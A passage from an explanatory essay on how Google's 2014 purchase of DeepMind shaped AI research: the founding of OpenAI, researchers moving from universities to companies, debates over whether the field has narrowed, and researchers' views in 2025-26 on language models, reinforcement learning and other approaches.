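Musk later said that the DeepMind purchase had alarmed him, and there is also evidence from the time that worry about Google helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that if someone was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for it to be someone other than Google.

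Altman's email was about Google in general, not DeepMind, and by then Google also employed Hinton, Dean and Sutskever, so Altman would have had some reason to worry even without the purchase. But Musk, who had tried to stop the sale, provided much of OpenAI's early money. OpenAI might have started later or with different backers if Google had not bought DeepMind.

At first OpenAI's research was much like DeepMind's. It trained programs to play games by reinforcement learning, and in 2019 one of them beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team battle game. By then it was also training language models, which needed far more computing power than donations could buy. That year it set up a company that could take investment, to "rapidly increase our investments in compute and talent", and Microsoft put in $1 billion. The same problem had persuaded Hassabis to sell DeepMind, though OpenAI's founders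 kept more control than he did.

### Researchers moving to companies

As a direct result of the purchase, some researchers left universities. In October 2014 DeepMind took over two small companies that had come out of Oxford University, Dark Blue Labs and Vision Factory, and hired their seven founders. One was Andrew Zisserman, whose group had come third in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Three of the seven were professors who kept part-time posts at Oxford.

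In 2021 Roman Jurowetzki and three colleagues published a study that followed researchers' affiliations from one paper to the next. They found a growing net flow of researchers from universities to companies, particularly from leading universities to Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Deep learning researchers and those whose papers had more citations were more likely to move.

MIT Sloan summarises a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who put figures on the change.

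| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI doctorates from North American universities who went to companies | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models built by companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Share of the time that a company, alone or with a university, held the best benchmark result | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

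The last row covers 20 benchmarks in areas such as image recognition, translation and robotics. Company co-authorship rose much less than companies' share of the largest models. Universities could still write papers, but most could not afford to train models of that size. Thompson said the research showed academics being "priced out".

Companies' influence on AI research is harder to measure. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites a finding that papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as others. Some of that gap must come from hiring, because Jurowetzki's group found that companies attract researchers who are already widely cited.

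### Whether research has become narrower

Companies' growing share would matter less if they studied the same range of subjects as universities. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) tested whether they do, using 1.84 million papers from arXiv, an online archive where scientists post work without waiting for peer review. They picked out the AI papers, used a program to sort the words in their summaries into topics, and kept 557 of those topics. Their database had counted DeepMind's papers as Google's, so they relabelled the papers listed on DeepMind's website.

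One of the three measures of variety, the Rao-Stirling index, combines how evenly papers are spread across topics with how different the topics are. For two topics with half the papers each, it is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × the distance between them. Topics that rarely appear in the same paper might have a distance of 0.9, giving a score of 0.45. Two closely related topics with a distance of 0.2 would score 0.10.

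By this measure, AI research became much more varied after 2012, including in the years just after the DeepMind sale, until the increase stopped in 2017. The paper's main results show no decline in variety for the field as a whole, although its title suggests a narrowing and some versions of the calculation do show a decline.

Companies' papers were less varied than other papers in random samples of 1,000. The difference was less clear when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations and adjusted for how much each had published. Companies were narrower in 15 of 18 versions of the calculation, but the gap was statistically significant at the 5% level in only five. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft. Leading universities seem to have had much the same interests as the companies that hired their graduates.

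The topics are also mostly subject areas, so a field can look varied even when its groups use similar methods. For example, a hundred groups might apply similar neural networks to X-rays, birdsong and tax returns.

Koch and Peterson estimated how many AI papers used each technique between 1993 and 2018. Papers on neural networks surged in 2013, while the number on alternatives such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks stayed about level, so the alternatives' share of the growing field shrank.

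One explanation for the narrowing of AI research is that researchers changed how they judged success. In 1987 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began holding speech-recognition contests, which were won by the program that was most accurate on unseen recordings. A hidden Markov model narrowly beat a rule-based system in the first contest and won easily the next year. Benchmarks then spread through the field. They gave every method a fair chance, but they rewarded accuracy rather than other qualities, such as being easy to explain or needing little data. After 2012 the safest way to publish a better score was to make a neural network bigger.

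Companies had more reason than universities to improve AI by adding data and computing power, because they had both. A senior scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that this approach guaranteed at least some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable.

Some researchers objected that the field was giving up theoretical understanding. At the 2017 NIPS conference, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted an award for a ten-year-old paper on kernel methods and compared deep learning to "alchemy", because nobody could explain why its techniques worked. LeCun replied angrily that preferring a worse method because it has a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. He had made much the same argument when he was in the minority.

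Koch and Peterson argue that AI made its fastest progress after researchers let outsiders set their goals, so they do not think the narrowing was simply a mistake. Their argument is hard to reconcile with the common belief that science advances best when scientists choose their own problems.

Neural networks have also spread to other sciences. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that since 2015 the number of papers using deep learning has grown faster than scientific output as a whole. The number using linear or logistic regression, whose few weights are easier to interpret, has stagnated or grown more slowly than output in their fields. *Deep Learning in Science* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2020) found that health science papers using deep learning had more citations on average, with a wider spread, but were less likely to draw together ideas from fields that are rarely combined.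 That is a correlation, and researchers may have chosen deep learning for problems within a single field.

### How much the purchase caused

The purchase cannot have caused the switch to neural networks, because the switch began before Google announced the deal at the end of January 2014. Koch and Peterson show the surge beginning in 2013, and *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) also treats 2013 as the first year of the new era. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) says the older methods faded from around 2014, which would fit the deal better, but it is summarising Koch and Peterson, whose own chart shows the change a year earlier.

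The ImageNet result explains the timing of the shift to deep learning much better than the purchase does. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that there was a "lot of stigma" around deep learning, and that it took a striking result on a benchmark everyone understood to change people's minds. He thinks the change might have taken many more years without it. DeepMind's Atari paper appeared over a year after the ImageNet contest and reported results on a benchmark that few people outside reinforcement learning used.

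Computing power also improved without DeepMind. Andrew Ng's group at Stanford had shown by 2009 that graphics processors could greatly speed up neural network training, and chipmakers were selling these processors to gamers in large numbers. By the end of 2013, Google Brain was over two years old, Google had bought Hinton's company, and Facebook had hired LeCun.

Researchers had begun moving into companies before the deal. The figures in Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson's paper start in 2000 and 2004, and comparing two distant years cannot show whether the trend sped up in 2014. DeepMind published too few papers to account for the change. Klinger and colleagues found that companies made up about 10% of participation in AI research, and DeepMind was one of many companies, though among the five most active.

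A few rich companies would have come to dominate AI research even if Google had not bought DeepMind. If Facebook had bought it instead, DeepMind's researchers would have worked for another large company with similar interests. If DeepMind had stayed independent, it would have needed much more money for computers within a few years, and would probably have ended up with a partner like Microsoft.

The purchase had more effect on particular projects and people. It gave research on reinforcement learning with neural networks a large, well-funded lab, and it probably brought forward AlphaGo and AlphaFold. Like the earlier purchase of Hinton's company, it showed other companies how much a team of researchers with no product could be worth. Its largest effect may have been indirect, through OpenAI. If the deal helped bring about OpenAI, it also contributed to ChatGPT, and so to the competition that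 led Google to merge DeepMind with Google Brain.

### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Language models now dominate AI the way neural networks did after 2013, and researchers disagree about whether they are enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American AI society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

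The result needs careful interpretation. Symbolic methods long dominated the AAAI's conference, so its community may be more sceptical than most. The question was about making existing systems bigger, so somebody could answer "unlikely" and still expect language models to be a large part of a general AI. Models have also improved a great deal since the survey.

François Chollet, creator of the widely used deep-learning software Keras, had already told Koch and Peterson that the field was well into diminishing returns. He guessed that ten-billion-dollar training runs might produce models only 20% better. That now looks too pessimistic, but he was talking only about gains from size, and developers have since found other ways to improve their models.

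Reinforcement learning, DeepMind's original speciality, is now used to train language models. A developer gives a model a mathematics problem with a known answer and has it write, say, 16 solutions. If four are correct, training makes the steps in those four more likely and the steps in the other twelve less likely. No person has to write out a worked solution. The leading models in 2026 combine this with training on text, so language modelling and reinforcement learning are no longer sharply separate approaches.

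In an April 2025 essay, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued that AI systems should learn mainly from their own experience. They expected systems trained on human writing to find it hard to go beyond what people already know. Early in 2026 Silver left Google DeepMind to pursue this approach at a new London company, Ineffable Intelligence. AlphaGo Zero supports his case, since it learned without human games and became stronger than the earlier versions that had used them. The main difficulty is that Go has exact rules and a clear winner, while the results of running a school or treating a patient may be uncertain and take years to appear.

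LeCun also thinks language models are the wrong route, for a different reason. He left Meta, Facebook's parent company, at the end of 2025 and started a company to build "world models", networks that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next. A child knows without reading about it that a glass pushed off a table will fall, and LeCun doubts that a program can get this kind of understanding from text.

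Others object to the way the field chooses its problems. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should judge work by its ideas instead of by small gains on benchmarks. It cites evidence that the ranking of methods often depends on which test set a researcher uses, and that random variation in training can be larger than the reported improvement. Judging work by its ideas would help minority approaches, which seldom beat the best language models on standard tests at first. But neural networks won acceptance through a benchmark, after reviewers had spent years judging them by their ideas and rejecting them.

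Symbolic methods survive mostly in combination with neural networks. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A symbolic program uses fixed rules to work out everything that follows from the given facts. If that doesn't solve the problem, a language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a line, and the symbolic program runs again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 test problems within the contest's time limit, while the best earlier method, which was purely symbolic, solved ten.
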